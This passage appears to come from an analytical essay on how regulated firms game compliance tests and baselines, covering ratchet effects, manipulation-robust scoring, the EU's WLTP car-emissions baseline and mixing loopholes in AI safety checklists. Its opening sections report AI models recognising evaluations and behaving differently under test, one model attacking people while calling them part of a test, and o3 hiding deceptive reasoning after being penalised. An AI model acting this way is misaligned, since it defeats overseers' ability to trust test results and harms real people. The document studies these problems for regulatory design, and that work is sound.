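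*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the situation in simulations. In its reasoning, the model often described the people it was attacking as part of the test, and gave invalid reasons for this. Volkswagen's cars polluted less when they detected a test, whereas the model used the supposed test as an excuse to behave worse.

Mythos 5's stated belief that the situation was simulated may not explain its attacks. It often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. Otherwise a developer could dismiss any failed safety test by saying the model knew it was being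 tested.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because the models were better trained or because they knew they were being tested. A regulator choosing between two versions of a model would need to know which explanation was right, and could not tell from a higher pass rate.

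### The limits of the Volkswagen comparison

Ferrara proposes calling any AI system a defeat device if it responds to signs of a test, changes its behaviour without disclosing this, and scores better as a result. Ferrara deliberately leaves intent out of the definition. That makes sense for judging whether a test result is reliable, since the result misleads the regulator whether or not anyone intended it to. But a regulator deciding whom to punish, or how to stop it happening again, has to know whether the developer designed the behaviour, training produced it by accident, or the model arrived at it through its own reasoning.

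Volkswagen's engineers designed their switch, and managers approved it. Electronics companies have similarly equipped some smartphones with software that raises their performance during common benchmarks. The closest known case among leading AI developers is Llama 4, which Ferrara counts as a defeat device. But Meta used two separate models, so neither had to detect a test. Nobody appears to have shown that an AI developer deliberately built a model to switch its behaviour during an official safety test.

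Accidental switches between tested and untested behavior have appeared in experiments. Kovařík and colleagues describe a study of digital organisms, small programs that copied themselves and evolved. The study's researchers wanted to prevent fast copying, so they measured each organism's speed in test episodes. The organisms evolved to copy slowly in those episodes and quickly at all other times. No one had planned this, and the organisms could not plan. It happened because the test removed only the organisms that copied quickly while being measured.

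Training an AI model can have a similar effect. If a developer tests a model, trains it to remove the faults found and tests it again, the model may lose the faults or show them only outside the tests. According to Kovařík and colleagues, when OpenAI penalised its o3 model for reasoning that revealed deception, the model learned to hide the signs but kept the bad behaviour. Ferrara argues that training has already produced defeat devices in leading models. The evidence comes largely from scenarios that researchers built to look for such behaviour, so it shows that the behaviour is possible but not how common it is in ordinary use.

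Claude 3.7's reasoning about the biology test was the model's own conduct, in the sense that its behaviour depended on how it interpreted the situation. Mythos 5's attacks may be another example. Calling this conduct doesn't imply that the model is conscious or wants anything. The line between conduct and a side effect is blurred, because a model's way of interpreting situations also comes from its training. Researchers have seen models notice tests, and some models act on what they noticed. They have not documented a model that passed an official safety test because it recognised the test and then caused serious harm in ordinary use.

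The Volkswagen comparison therefore helps explain how a test can fail but is little help in deciding who is responsible. Volkswagen's managers knew the truth and could eventually admit it, whereas an AI developer may report misleading results in good faith. The two-state model also assumes that someone compares the cost of complying with the expected penalty. If a switch arises by accident, nobody makes that comparison, and a larger penalty can only give the developer a reason to look for the switch. A stricter test might still make matters worse by leading developers to train their models harder to pass it, but nobody has measured this effect.

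### A player the theory leaves out

Even a deliberate switch undermines the main remedy in strategic classification. In the earlier example, passing was worth 10 to a developer and each point cost 2, so a regulator that wanted true scores of at least 70 could set the mark at 75. Suppose a switch is also available at a total expected cost of 8. The switch is then cheaper than raising the score in the usual way for any developer that needs more than four points. At a mark of 75, every developer with a true score below 71 uses the switch and passes. If the regulator raises the mark to 90, these developers still pass, and those with true scores from 71 to 85 start using the switch too.

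When developers' products behave differently under test, no pass mark can separate the good products from the bad, because a bad product can score high as easily as a good one. Refitting the rule each round would not help, because all the data would come from tests. The rule could stop changing without the regulator having learned anything about how the products behave in ordinary use.

The theory also has too few players when the model itself behaves differently in tests. Hardt and colleagues' game treats the product as a set of features that the firm controls, but an AI developer may be unable to control, or even observe, how its model behaves outside tests. The developer then has the same problem with its model as the regulator has with the developer.

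Kovařík and colleagues treat the AI as a player in a game where an evaluator tests one copy of a model and decides whether to release another. If the model cannot distinguish the two situations, it has to follow the same strategy in both, and the test is informative. The game describes a company that sincerely wants to know whether its model is safe, but a regulator usually depends on a company that also wants to pass. If that company finds that its model recognises the test, it may have to delay the release while a rival that never looked goes ahead. A theory of AI compliance tests would need to include the regulator, the developer and the model, and to allow for a developer that would rather not find out whether its model recognises the test.

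## Influencing the baseline for the next target

Even a developer that reports its results honestly may hold back, because the regulator may use them to set the next round's target. Economists call this incentive the ratchet effect.

Suppose an AI developer gains 1 unit for each point its safety score is above the regulator's target and loses 1 unit for each point below it. Raising the score by *y* points costs *y*²/20 units, and the developer must repeat the work every round. If the target never changes, the developer raises its score by 10 points, because an eleventh would cost more than it earned.

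Suppose there are two rounds, the first target is 0, and the regulator will set the second target at 80 per cent of the first-round gain. Each point the developer gains in the first round then raises the target it must meet in the second by 0.8 points. How much the developer holds back in the first round depends on how much it values the second round relative to the first.

| Weight on the second round | Gain in the first round | Second target | Gain in the second round |
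|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 6.4 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4.8 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 10 |

In the first round, the most patient developer makes only about a quarter of the improvement it would make under a fixed target. If it gained the full 10 points in that round, its total payoff would be 2.3, compared with 4.9 if it holds back. Every developer gains 10 points in the second round because no later target depends on the result.

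The problem gets worse over many rounds. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) analyses this case in economic planning, where basing future targets on current performance was almost universal. Suppose that the target moves a share λ of the way towards the latest result in each round, and that the developer discounts the future at a rate *r* per round. An extra point now raises every later target, which reduces the effective reward for that point to *r*/(*r* + λ) of the stated reward. With a discount rate of 10 per cent and a target that moves halfway each time, the effective reward is only a sixth of the stated one, and the developer gains 1.7 points a round instead of 10. If the target moved only a tenth of the way, the developer would gain 5 points, but the target would lag further behind what developers can do.

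### What a promise can achieve

Weitzman assumed that the planner announces a rule for revising targets and then follows it. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, dropped that assumption because planners rarely commit to such a rule in practice. In their model a firm is either efficient or inefficient, and only the firm knows which. The planner offers a bonus for each unit of output, plus or minus a lump sum, sees how much the firm produces, and then offers new terms for a second round.

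If the planner learns that the firm is efficient, it sets second-round terms that leave the firm no profit. An efficient firm can prevent this by producing only as much as an inefficient one would. It does so if the bonus it gives up now, less the effort it saves, is smaller than the later profit it protects. At intermediate bonuses it does so only some of the time, so the planner can only partly infer the firm's efficiency from low output.

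Freixas and colleagues worked through an example in which costs rise with the square of output. An efficient firm is certain to reveal that it is efficient only if the first-round bonus is at least √(δE/(E − I)) times the value of output to the planner, net of the cost of raising the money. E and I are the productivities of the efficient and inefficient firms, and δ is the weight on the second round. If δ is 0.9 and the efficient firm is twice as productive, the planner must pay 1.34 times what the output is worth. If the efficient firm is only 10 per cent more productive, the planner must pay 3.15 times what it is worth. Concealment is therefore hardest to prevent when firms put a high weight on the second round and are almost equally productive. The planner usually does better to allow concealment then, because it gains little from knowing which firm is more efficient.

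A planner never does worse by committing, because it can promise the terms it would have chosen anyway. In the AI example, a regulator that credibly promised to leave the target alone would get 10 points in both rounds. But a promise to revise the target by a known formula does not remove the ratchet effect, as the many-round calculation shows. To remove it, the regulator has to promise that a developer's own results will not make that developer's later targets harder.

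Freixas and colleagues suggest several reasons why planners avoid such promises. A successor may not feel bound by them, and a complete plan would have to specify how each future discovery would change the terms. The second problem is especially serious in AI, because a regulator can hardly list what models might be able to do in five years.

When a rule-setter can commit to its future rules, repetition may even help it induce effort. *Stateful Strategic Regression* (2021) considers agents whose effort has lasting effects, so early work still counts in every later round. The number of rounds needed to induce a given total effort grows only with the square root of that effort, so doubling the rounds can produce about four times the effort.

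### Why performative prediction misses the ratchet

Perdomo and colleagues note that their theory includes strategic classification as a special case, but the agents in that case respond only to the rule in force. In the two-round example, a regulator that retrained would see a gain of 2.8 points and take this as the normal response to a reward of 1. A second regulator with the same reward and first target, but no plan to raise the target, would see a gain of 10 points. The distribution map D(θ) assigns only one distribution to each rule, so it cannot describe both regulators' data.

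The theory leaves out people's motives, so foresight is hard to add to it. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), a survey of the field, treats this omission as the main difference between the theory and models that give agents a utility function. In Brown and colleagues' version, people respond in stages, and the data can depend on past rules but still not on rules they expect.

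Haghtalab and colleagues study a long-lived agent that looks ahead, and their remedy of reacting late also works here. If the regulator waited five rounds before raising the target, a developer that discounts each round by a tenth would give the increase a weight of 0.59. It would gain 5.3 points in the first round instead of 2.8.

### Rivals that want a stricter rule

A regulator can also weaken the ratchet by basing the target on several developers' results. If it used the average of five equal developers, each one's result would count for a fifth, and a patient developer acting alone would gain 8.6 points. If all five agreed to hold back, each one's gain would return to 2.8 points. Meyer and Vickers show in *Performance Comparisons and Dynamic Incentives* that comparing firms can strengthen or weaken their long-run incentives, so this isn't a safe remedy everywhere. *Turning the Ratchet*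 (2024), however, finds that a single employer can regain some power to commit by dealing with several long-lived workers whose contracts depend on one another.

*Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports laboratory experiments that found substantial ratchet effects when there was no competition in the labour market, and almost none when there was. The result probably transfers poorly to regulation, because an AI company that wants European customers cannot choose another European regulator the way a worker can look for another employer.

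Competition between the regulated firms may matter more. Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, models a regulator that sets a provisional standard, then revises it after seeing how cheaply firms have learned to meet it. A monopolist has reason to innovate less, so that the regulator will relax the standard. A firm with rivals may innovate more, because a stricter standard will cost its rivals more than it costs the firm. Puller found that this second motive can be strong enough that a regulator that cannot commit to a standard in advance gets more clean technology than one that can.

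Puller gives examples of both motives. Analysts have accused American carmakers of deliberately developing emissions technology slowly in the 1970s to delay tougher standards. Whirlpool invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stricter rules, and a competitor complained that it was using regulation to gain an advantage. These cases show that the motives are plausible, though a company can favour a rule that hurts its rivals and also believe in it. A regulator may also hesitate to tighten a standard if doing so would drive the less innovative firms out of business. This would be a real concern with only five or ten AI companies.

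### The starting point for Europe's car targets

European carmakers had an unusually easy way to influence a baseline when the EU replaced the old NEDC test with the WLTP, which gives higher readings for the same car. In November 2017 the European Commission proposed that carmakers cut average carbon dioxide emissions from 2021 levels by 15 per cent by 2025 and 30 per cent by 2030. But the EU had not yet set the 2021 starting level in WLTP terms. It planned to calculate it by multiplying the old limit of 95 grams per kilometre by the ratio of WLTP to NEDC readings for cars sold in 2020.

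A carmaker whose cars emitted 100 grams in the old test and 116 in the new one would have a ratio of 1.16, and so a limit of about 110 grams. If it declared 121 grams for the new test instead, its limit would rise to about 115. Declaring the higher figure would not risk a fine in 2020, because the EU still judged that year's emissions by the old test. In Freixas and colleagues' terms, concealment cost almost nothing, so even an impatient firm had a reason to conceal.

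In July 2018 the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, reported on 114 sets of test data. Carmakers had declared WLTP emissions an average of 4.5 per cent, and up to 13 per cent, higher than the measured values, according to de Carbonnel's Reuters report, *EU warns carmakers manipulating new emissions tests*. The law stopped them from declaring too little but had no specific provision against declaring too much.

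The JRC also described ways of raising the measurements themselves. Data from two cars showed that the test had begun with a depleted battery, so the engine burned extra fuel to recharge it. The JRC found other tests with the stop-start system switched off, and patterns of gear changes that increased emissions. The Commission said there was some evidence that manufacturers set up cars differently for the two tests, to get a high reading in the new one and a low reading in the old one. Its commissioners for climate and industry sent the evidence in a letter to the lawmakers negotiating the new targets, and Transport & Environment published the letter as *European Commission finds evidence of car industry manipulating WLTP tests*.

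Müller (2018) reported in *EU carmakers 'inflating' emissions to skew carbon targets* that the industry denied any trickery. The German carmakers' association said that reporting higher emissions "would be counterproductive". Volkswagen said that independent institutions carried out the tests and ruled out any artificial increase for its brands, and the French group PSA said there was "no cheating". A high official figure can indeed put off buyers and raise car taxes, but this does not explain why the declared values were higher than the measured ones.

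In 2019, lawmakers changed the formula to use measured values for the targets from 2025 onwards, and manufacturers had to submit a measured value for nearly every car they registered in 2020. *2025 and 2030 CO2 emission targets for Light Duty Vehicles* (Suarez, Komnos and colleagues, 2023) calculates the result from more than 11 million cars. The declared values in 2020 were 4.8 per cent above the measured ones on average, excluding electric cars. The second row of the table is a rough estimate of what would have happened if the EU had used the declared values.

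| Values used | Ratio of new to old readings | Baseline (g/km) | 2025 target | 2030 target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured, as the law required | 1.157 | 110.1 | 93.6 | 49.5 |
| Declared | 1.211 | About 115 | About 98 | About 52 |

(The 2030 figures reflect the 55 per cent cut that the EU adopted in 2023.) The change therefore made the 2025 target about 4 grams stricter. At €95 per gram, those 4 grams are worth roughly €400 per car to a manufacturer that would otherwise have missed its target.

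The fix was incomplete. The targets for 2021 to 2024 still used declared values, and each manufacturer's target depended on its own ratio. From 2025 the baseline is an industry-wide average, so one firm's exaggeration would have helped it less. But the Volkswagen group's pool had about a quarter of the registrations that counted, so its values could still have affected the average. The measured values include a correction for the battery's charge, but disabling the stop-start system would raise both the measured and the declared values.

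The gap between declared and measured values is well established, but manufacturers' motive is unclear. Suarez and colleagues point out that manufacturers had long declared slightly high figures so that cars from the production line would not fail later checks. The test procedure also requires a margin of 1 per cent if the manufacturer runs only one test, but none if it runs three. Caution might explain much of the rest, but the margins varied widely. Hyundai and Kia averaged less than 2 per cent, while Seat and Ford's German company averaged more than 6.

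A good test would be to check whether the margins shrank in 2021, when a high figure began to count against the manufacturer. Manufacturers had to calculate measured values for individual cars only in 2020, so these data don't allow that test.

### AI duties that depend on other developers

The EU AI Act contains similar moving baselines. Its compute threshold is based on "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act also requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art. A developer that publishes a better safety test may therefore raise the standard for its own next model, which gives it a reason to keep the test private. A developer far ahead of its rivals in testing may instead want to publish, for the reason Puller describes. Both incentives follow from the wording of the law, but nobody appears to have shown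 that a developer has acted on either.

The EU's Code of Practice uses a different comparison, lightening some duties for a model if its developer can show that it is at least as safe as a suitable reference model. This saves repeated work, but a lenient assessment of the reference model could carry over to later models compared with it. Here too, the evidence shows only that a written rule creates an incentive, not that developers have acted on it.

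Companies have also tied their standards to what competitors do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, said the company might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Without conditions like these, one careless release could lower the standard for a whole industry, because each company could cite the one before it. The clause shows that a company considered the possibility. Its rationale is sensible, since withholding a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is already available.

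*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025), which collects companies' statements to officials, provides more direct evidence that developers try to influence how regulators measure AI. In 2023 OpenAI suggested that the American government concentrate on developing "nascent" methods of evaluating risks and capabilities. In 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used the same idea in the company's response to a Californian bill, calling the immaturity of the science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge argue that evaluations and benchmarks can steer regulators towards voluntary standards and establish the industry as the technical authority.

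These statements are on the record, but their effect on any particular rule is uncertain. Yew and Judge say they are not claiming the methods fail to protect people. The companies' advice was also largely correct, given how many errors researchers later found in well-regarded benchmarks. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and produced SWE-bench Verified, which gave it a say in what others would measure. That is evidence that it could influence a future baseline, but no regulator has yet used either benchmark as one.

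### Releasing a model that nobody uses

*Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) shows that a new model could change a regulator's decision merely by being available. In the paper's game, two parties each choose an AI model to bargain for them. The regulator sets the market's rules, such as how much each side knows and whether the models may exchange messages, to make the outcome as fair or as efficient as possible.

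In one example, four models are available and the regulator has found rules that give Alice 0.49 and Bob 0.50, with a fairness score of 1.00. Alice then releases a fifth model. Under the existing rules she would use it, and fairness would fall to 0.976. The regulator therefore switches to its next best rules, under which fairness is 0.990. Neither side uses the new model under those rules, but Alice now gets 0.52 and Bob 0.46. Shapira and colleagues call this the "poisoned apple" effect.

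To see how often poisoned apples might occur, the researchers used records from other research of about 80,000 games played by 13 language models. They compared the same market with and without an additional model more than 50,000 times. After 43 to 53 per cent of releases, the regulator's previous rules were no longer the best. Many releases helped one side and hurt the other, and in some settings up to about three in ten of those cases were poisoned apples.

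Letting the regulator ban one model made the effect more common. When the models bargained and the regulator wanted fairness, the rate rose from 25.0 to 40.6 per cent. The option to ban adds possible responses, so a release can change the regulator's choice in more ways. The rate eventually fell as the regulator was allowed to ban more models.

The games are real interactions between language models, but the imaginary regulator knows how every model would perform under every set of rules and changes the rules at once, which no actual regulator could do. The researchers added each model in turn, so the releases were not strategic. The results therefore show that a developer could sometimes gain from such a release, but not that any developer has planned one. The mechanism could still apply to a legal standard that refers to the most advanced models, since a model can set that standard even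 if few people use it.

### Telling influence from expert advice

Regulators need developers' help to set a baseline, because developers know most about what is achievable. Advice that suits the company giving it may still be right, so self-interest alone does not show manipulation. A figure that changes with the company's incentives while the product stays the same would be stronger evidence. This is why the carmakers' margins after 2020 would be so informative. Plosser and Santos found evidence of this kind by comparing different banks' risk estimates for the same loans.

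An AI regulator could ask several developers to estimate the cost of the same safety measure. If the estimates differed mainly according to who would benefit from a weak standard, the regulator would have reason to discount them. It could also compare what a company tells officials with what it tells its own engineers or investors. A company should have to explain why it calls a test unreliable when a law might use it but relies on the same test for its own release decisions.

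Figures that developers recorded before they knew a baseline would depend on them are more trustworthy than figures they prepared for a baseline. The AI Office could therefore collect measurements for some time before deciding which to use in a rule. This would work less well with companies that already expect any measurement to become a target.

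## Scoring rules designed to withstand gaming

A regulator that expects companies to game its measurements can adjust how much weight it gives each one. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) argues that a regulator should commit in advance to giving manipulable data less weight than the data seem to warrant.

In one model, each agent has a natural score, which the decision-maker wants to know, and a gaming ability. Agents with greater gaming ability raise their scores more for each unit of weight the rule gives the score. If everyone had the same ability, the decision-maker could recover the natural scores by subtracting the same amount from every observed score. Because abilities differ, a high observed score may reflect a high natural score or a strong gaming ability. Increasing the weight encourages more gaming, which makes observed scores less informative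 about natural scores.

Suppose the best weight for a score is 1 when nobody games it. Once the score affects decisions, retraining might settle at a stable weight of 0.7, which best fits the data produced under that weight. Frankel and Kartik proved that the optimal weight is lower, say 0.6. A small cut from 0.7 barely worsens the fit, because the error is nearly flat around its minimum. But even that small cut reduces gaming, which makes the data more informative.

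The regulator must then keep the rule fixed. With the weight at 0.6, the cleaner data would seem to justify a weight of about 0.75, but refitting the rule to that data would bring the gaming back. Competing lenders can't easily hold to such a rule, since a bank that underuses credit scores loses out to banks that use them fully, but a regulator has no such rivals.

### An example with two tests

Suppose a regulator estimates the quality of AI models from two tests, A and B. Honest scores on the tests are unrelated and have a standard deviation of 1, and quality equals 1.4 times the score on A plus the score on B. Half of the developers cannot game either test. For each unit of weight, the other half raise their scores by 2 points on A and by a quarter of a point on B. (The quality formula and the eightfold difference in ease of gaming come from a simulation by Björkegren, Blumenstock and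 Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*.)

If the regulator gives the tests weights *a* and *b*, and subtracts the average effect of gaming from every estimate, its average squared error is:

(1.4 − *a*)² + (1 − *b*)² + (2*a*² + *b*²/4)²/4

The first two terms are the loss from using the wrong weights for honest scores. The last term is the loss from not knowing which developers have gamed the tests.

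| Rule | Weight on A | Weight on B | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take scores at face value | 1.4 | 1 | 4.35 |
| Ignore both tests | 0 | 0 | 2.96 |
| Drop test A | 0 | 0.97 | 1.97 |
| Stable rule | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Optimal rule | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

Taking the scores at face value is worse than ignoring them. Dropping the easily gamed test reduces the error, but the error is still more than twice that of the optimal rule, because even a gamed score contains some information.

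Retraining eventually reaches the stable rule, which does nearly as well here as the optimal one. Before that, the weight on A falls from 1.4 to 0.42, rises to 1.15 and keeps swinging for several more rounds. A regulator that knew how developers would respond could adopt the optimal rule directly.

The example assumes that gaming ability is unrelated to quality. If the developers with the safest models were also the best at gaming, perhaps because they had the best engineers, a gamed score would be a sign of quality, and test A would deserve more weight. If careless developers gamed the most, test A would deserve less weight.

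Frankel and Kartik also treat every response as gaming, so their model doesn't account for the fact that a lower weight on a test gives developers less reason to make real improvements on it. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, found that under a rule with a pass mark, a decision-maker who foresees gaming sets a stricter mark and gets more improvement as a result.

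### Paying people to fool an algorithm

The best experimental test of this approach comes from Kenya, where many people borrow through smartphone apps that base loan sizes on records of their phone activity. For *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight built a similar app and recruited 1,557 adults in Nairobi to install it. Financial regulations prevented them from making loans, so they paid weekly rewards instead.

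The researchers first measured how hard each kind of behaviour was to change. In some weeks participants received a flat payment whatever they did, which showed how they normally used their phones. In other weeks the app offered a random amount for one behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. The researchers estimated the cost of manipulation from how much people responded. They assumed, as in the earlier examples, that this cost rises with the square of the change, which makes the response proportional to the payment.

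By these estimates, a payment of one cent per action would lead an average participant to send about 29 more texts a week but make only about two more calls. People could hardly change the average length of their calls. The ability to manipulate also varied, with someone at the 90th percentile finding it twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

The researchers then offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) to participants whose phone use looked like that of a particular type of person, such as a high earner. They randomly assigned each participant an ordinary scoring rule or one designed to withstand manipulation. Some participants learned only what the app was meant to predict, while others also saw the formula and a calculator that showed what they would earn.

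Both rules for income rewarded outgoing calls and penalised texts, because high earners made more calls and sent fewer texts. The ordinary rule deducted about 0.4 cents for each text sent. The robust rule kept most of the reward for calls but cut the deduction for texts to about 0.1 cents. It partly made up for this by penalising evening texts, which people found harder to manipulate.

The table covers all the characteristics the app tried to guess. It shows the root mean squared error, a measure of the typical gap between what a rule paid people and what it should have paid them given their true characteristics.

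| Rule | Formula secret | Formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the ordinary rule increased its error by 23 per cent. Björkegren and colleagues report that switching to the robust rule cut this increase to 9.3 per cent, but they measured this against the error of the secret ordinary rule. Disclosing the robust rule increased its own error by 11 per cent.

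The robust rule's error was 11 per cent lower than the ordinary rule's when participants knew the formula (p = 0.021), but only 2 per cent lower when they did not, and the smaller difference could have been due to chance. This makes sense, because participants who had to guess the formula often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction. For income alone, the robust rule did 5 per cent better with disclosure, but too few people faced that rule for the result to be reliable.

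The experiment supports the principle better than any exact figure. Phone use explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in income or intelligence, so both rules predicted them poorly. The researchers' model predicted that disclosure would raise the ordinary rule's error to $7.78, but the actual error was $4.64. Its prediction for the robust rule was close. The estimates have also changed between drafts. In 2023, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* estimated the losses from disclosure at 17 and 6 per cent.

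### From phone users to AI companies

A regulator would struggle to repeat this experiment with AI companies. Björkegren and colleagues offered different payments to hundreds of people, enough to average out individual differences. With five companies, one unusual response would dominate the estimate. The regulator would also learn little about how gaming ability varies, which determines how far it should reduce a weight.

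Participants also had little reason to hide how easily they could change their behaviour. But in a version of the ratchet effect, an AI company that knew a trial would set the weights in a future rule could hold back during the trial, so that a test it found easy to game looked robust.

Companies also have far more at stake than participants who could earn a few dollars. They would probably respond more like the fraudster Björkegren and colleagues mention, who used 30 SIM cards to study a Kenyan lender's decisions for several months, then took $30,000 in a day.

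A regulator could pay an independent laboratory to game each proposed test and record how much effort each extra point took. A leading developer would not need the same amount of effort, but the results might show which tests were much easier to game than others.

Even informed guesses may be useful. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, including researchers and online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the payments. The predictions correlated only weakly (0.30) with the costs measured in the experiment. Björkegren and colleagues' online appendix (2026) estimates that, for income, rules designed from these guesses would have achieved about four fifths of the improvement that rules designed from the measured costs did, but for intelligence they would have achieved none.

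The 2020 draft simulated a larger mistake, in which the designer thought manipulation cost twice as much as it did and missed the links between behaviours. The gaming-resistant rule's average squared error rose from 1.9 to 10.8, but an ordinary rule's error was almost 4,000. The researchers chose an example in which ordinary rules fail badly, so the size of the gap means little, but the result does show that a rough allowance for gaming can be much better than none.

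### Two failing models that pass together

Some requirements have a flaw that no choice of weights can fix. Suppose that a safety rule requires an AI service to answer fewer than 10 per cent of dangerous questions about biology, and fewer than 10 per cent of dangerous questions about hacking. A developer has two models:

| Service | Biology questions answered | Hacking questions answered | Result |
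|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 16% | 2% | Fail |
| Model 2 | 2% | 16% | Fail |
| Each request sent to one of the two at random | 9% | 9% | Pass |

The developer has not made either model safer and could even have made matters worse. If each model always responds to a given question the same way, a persistent user can repeat the question until it has reached both models. That user can get answers to at least 16 per cent of the questions on each subject, which neither model would provide alone.

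*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) works out which requirements have this flaw. In its model, the regulator cannot look inside an AI service and sees only how it performs on a sample of cases. Each developer has an evidence distribution, meaning the probability of each possible test result for its service. The developer pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence, which sets how much it can earn for each test result.

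The regulator wants to keep out every non-compliant developer by ensuring that it expects to earn no more than the fee, and to offer every compliant developer a licence that earns more than the fee. Singh and colleagues proved that the regulator can achieve both aims if and only if the set of non-compliant evidence distributions is closed and convex. The set is convex if it contains every mixture of its members, so that mixing two failing models never produces one that passes, and closed if it contains its boundary, so that a developer exactly on the limit fails.

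The need for convexity follows from how averages work. Suppose that two failing models have evidence distributions P and Q, and that neither can expect to earn more than the fee *C* from any licence. A service that sends a share λ of its requests to the first model and the rest to the second can then expect to earn:

λ × (earnings under P) + (1 − λ) × (earnings under Q) ≤ *C*

Any set of licences that keeps out two non-compliant models also keeps out every mixture of them. If the law counts one of those mixtures as compliant, the regulator must either admit a non-compliant model or refuse the compliant mixture. Conversely, if the set of non-compliant distributions is closed and convex, a standard result in geometry shows that a flat boundary can separate it from any compliant distribution. The regulator can turn that boundary into a licence that pays only the compliant developer more than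 the fee.

A non-compliant model can always pass a finite test by luck, so keeping non-compliant developers out means making entry unprofitable for them on average. If a licence is worth up to €1 billion and the fee is €10 million, a non-compliant developer must have at most a 1 per cent chance of winning the full licence. If the licence were worth €10 billion and the fee stayed the same, the limit would be 0.1 per cent. A test strict enough for a small company may therefore be too lenient for a large one, unless the fee rises with what the company stands to earn.

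### Checklists and worst-group rules

A checklist fails any developer that misses at least one item. The set of failures on each item may be convex, but the combined set usually isn't, because a mixture of one model that fails on biology and another that fails on hacking may pass both. Safety rules often take this form because regulators rarely want a good result on one danger to excuse a bad result on another.

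Developers can also pass a requirement for the worst-served group by randomly mixing models that each fail it. Suppose a medical AI must be more than 70 per cent accurate for both men and women. One model is right 90 per cent of the time for men and 60 per cent for women, and another has the reverse results. Both fail, but a system that picks one of them at random for each patient, with equal probability, is right 75 per cent of the time for each group and passes.

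Singh and colleagues give a simple check for scoring rules with a pass mark, which is that a mixture of two models must never score higher than the better one. Scoring by the lowest accuracy across groups fails this check, because two models that each score 60 can form a mixture that scores 75. Scoring by average accuracy over all the test questions passes, because the mixture's score is then an average of the two models' scores and can't exceed the higher one.

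Whether the mixture is a loophole depends on what the regulator wants. A regulator that cares only about average results might reasonably accept the medical mixture, because patients who use the service once get 75 per cent accuracy on average. The mixture of dangerous models is harder to defend, because a malicious user can keep trying. But the theorem applies to both, because it is only about whether the regulator can enforce the requirement as written.

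### The price of closing the loophole

The cautious solution is to treat every mixture of failing models as failing too. This keeps out all non-compliant developers, but it also excludes some honest ones. In the example with dangerous questions, the two percentages must then add up to less than 10. A developer with a single model that answers 6 per cent of the questions on each subject comfortably meets the original requirement, but would now have to stay out because the regulator can't distinguish that model from a mixture of two failing ones by test results alone.

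The new rule excludes half of the combinations the old one allowed, and the excluded share grows as the checklist gets longer. With ten subjects and a limit of 10 per cent on each, the ten percentages would have to add up to less than 10, so a model that performed equally well on all subjects would have to stay below 1 per cent on each.

A regulator could set a looser limit on the average, but models with serious failures would then pass. If the average of the two percentages had to be below 10, both failing models would pass on their own, because each has an average of 9.

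Singh and colleagues tested the cautious approach in a simulation with three forbidden patterns of results, which a developer mixed in equal parts. The developer got a licence when the regulator compared its results with each forbidden pattern separately, but entry was unprofitable when the regulator also ruled out mixtures.

The problem exists partly because the regulator sees only the results. If it could require developers to disclose how they route requests and test each model separately, it could keep the original limits and reject the mixture. The EU's AI Office may therefore be able to enforce checklists that an outside tester could not. It would still need to find any models that a developer did not disclose.

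### Assumptions that fail for frontier AI

To reduce the weight on manipulable data, the regulator must know roughly how much effort gaming takes and how much that effort varies. It knows neither for frontier AI, and a new training method can make a difficult trick easy before the regulator finishes measuring the effort involved. The convexity theorem doesn't require this information, so officials can check a draft rule for the mixing problem before any company responds to it.

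The theorem assumes that a developer knows its own evidence distribution and stays out if it expects to lose money. An AI company may not know how often its model will fail, and it might release a model at a loss to keep up with a rival. Singh and colleagues also consider one developer at a time, whose outcome doesn't depend on what others do. This is a poor description of a few competing companies, although in principle a regulator might be able to use their rivalry to learn more than it could from any of them alone.

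Neither approach detects a dangerous model that recognises tests and behaves well during them. In the theorem, such a model has a compliant evidence distribution, so the regulator would admit it even if the set of non-compliant distributions were closed and convex.

In Frankel and Kartik's model the decision-maker commits to one rule, and in Singh and colleagues' model the regulator offers one set of licences, so neither covers companies that try to influence the rules in the next round. For example, if the regulator lowers the weight on any test that companies appear to game, a company could visibly game a test that favours its rivals.

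## Secret tests, random audits and penalties

A regulator can check whether a score is true instead of giving less weight to scores that developers can fake. Lenders verify incomes and tax offices audit returns, but most research on strategic classification leaves such checks out. In that research, the rule-maker can only give less weight to a feature that people can fake, which hurts the honest people whom the feature would have helped. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) lets the rule-maker also choose how often to check each claim and how heavily to penalise a false one.

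In their model, an agent stops gaming when:

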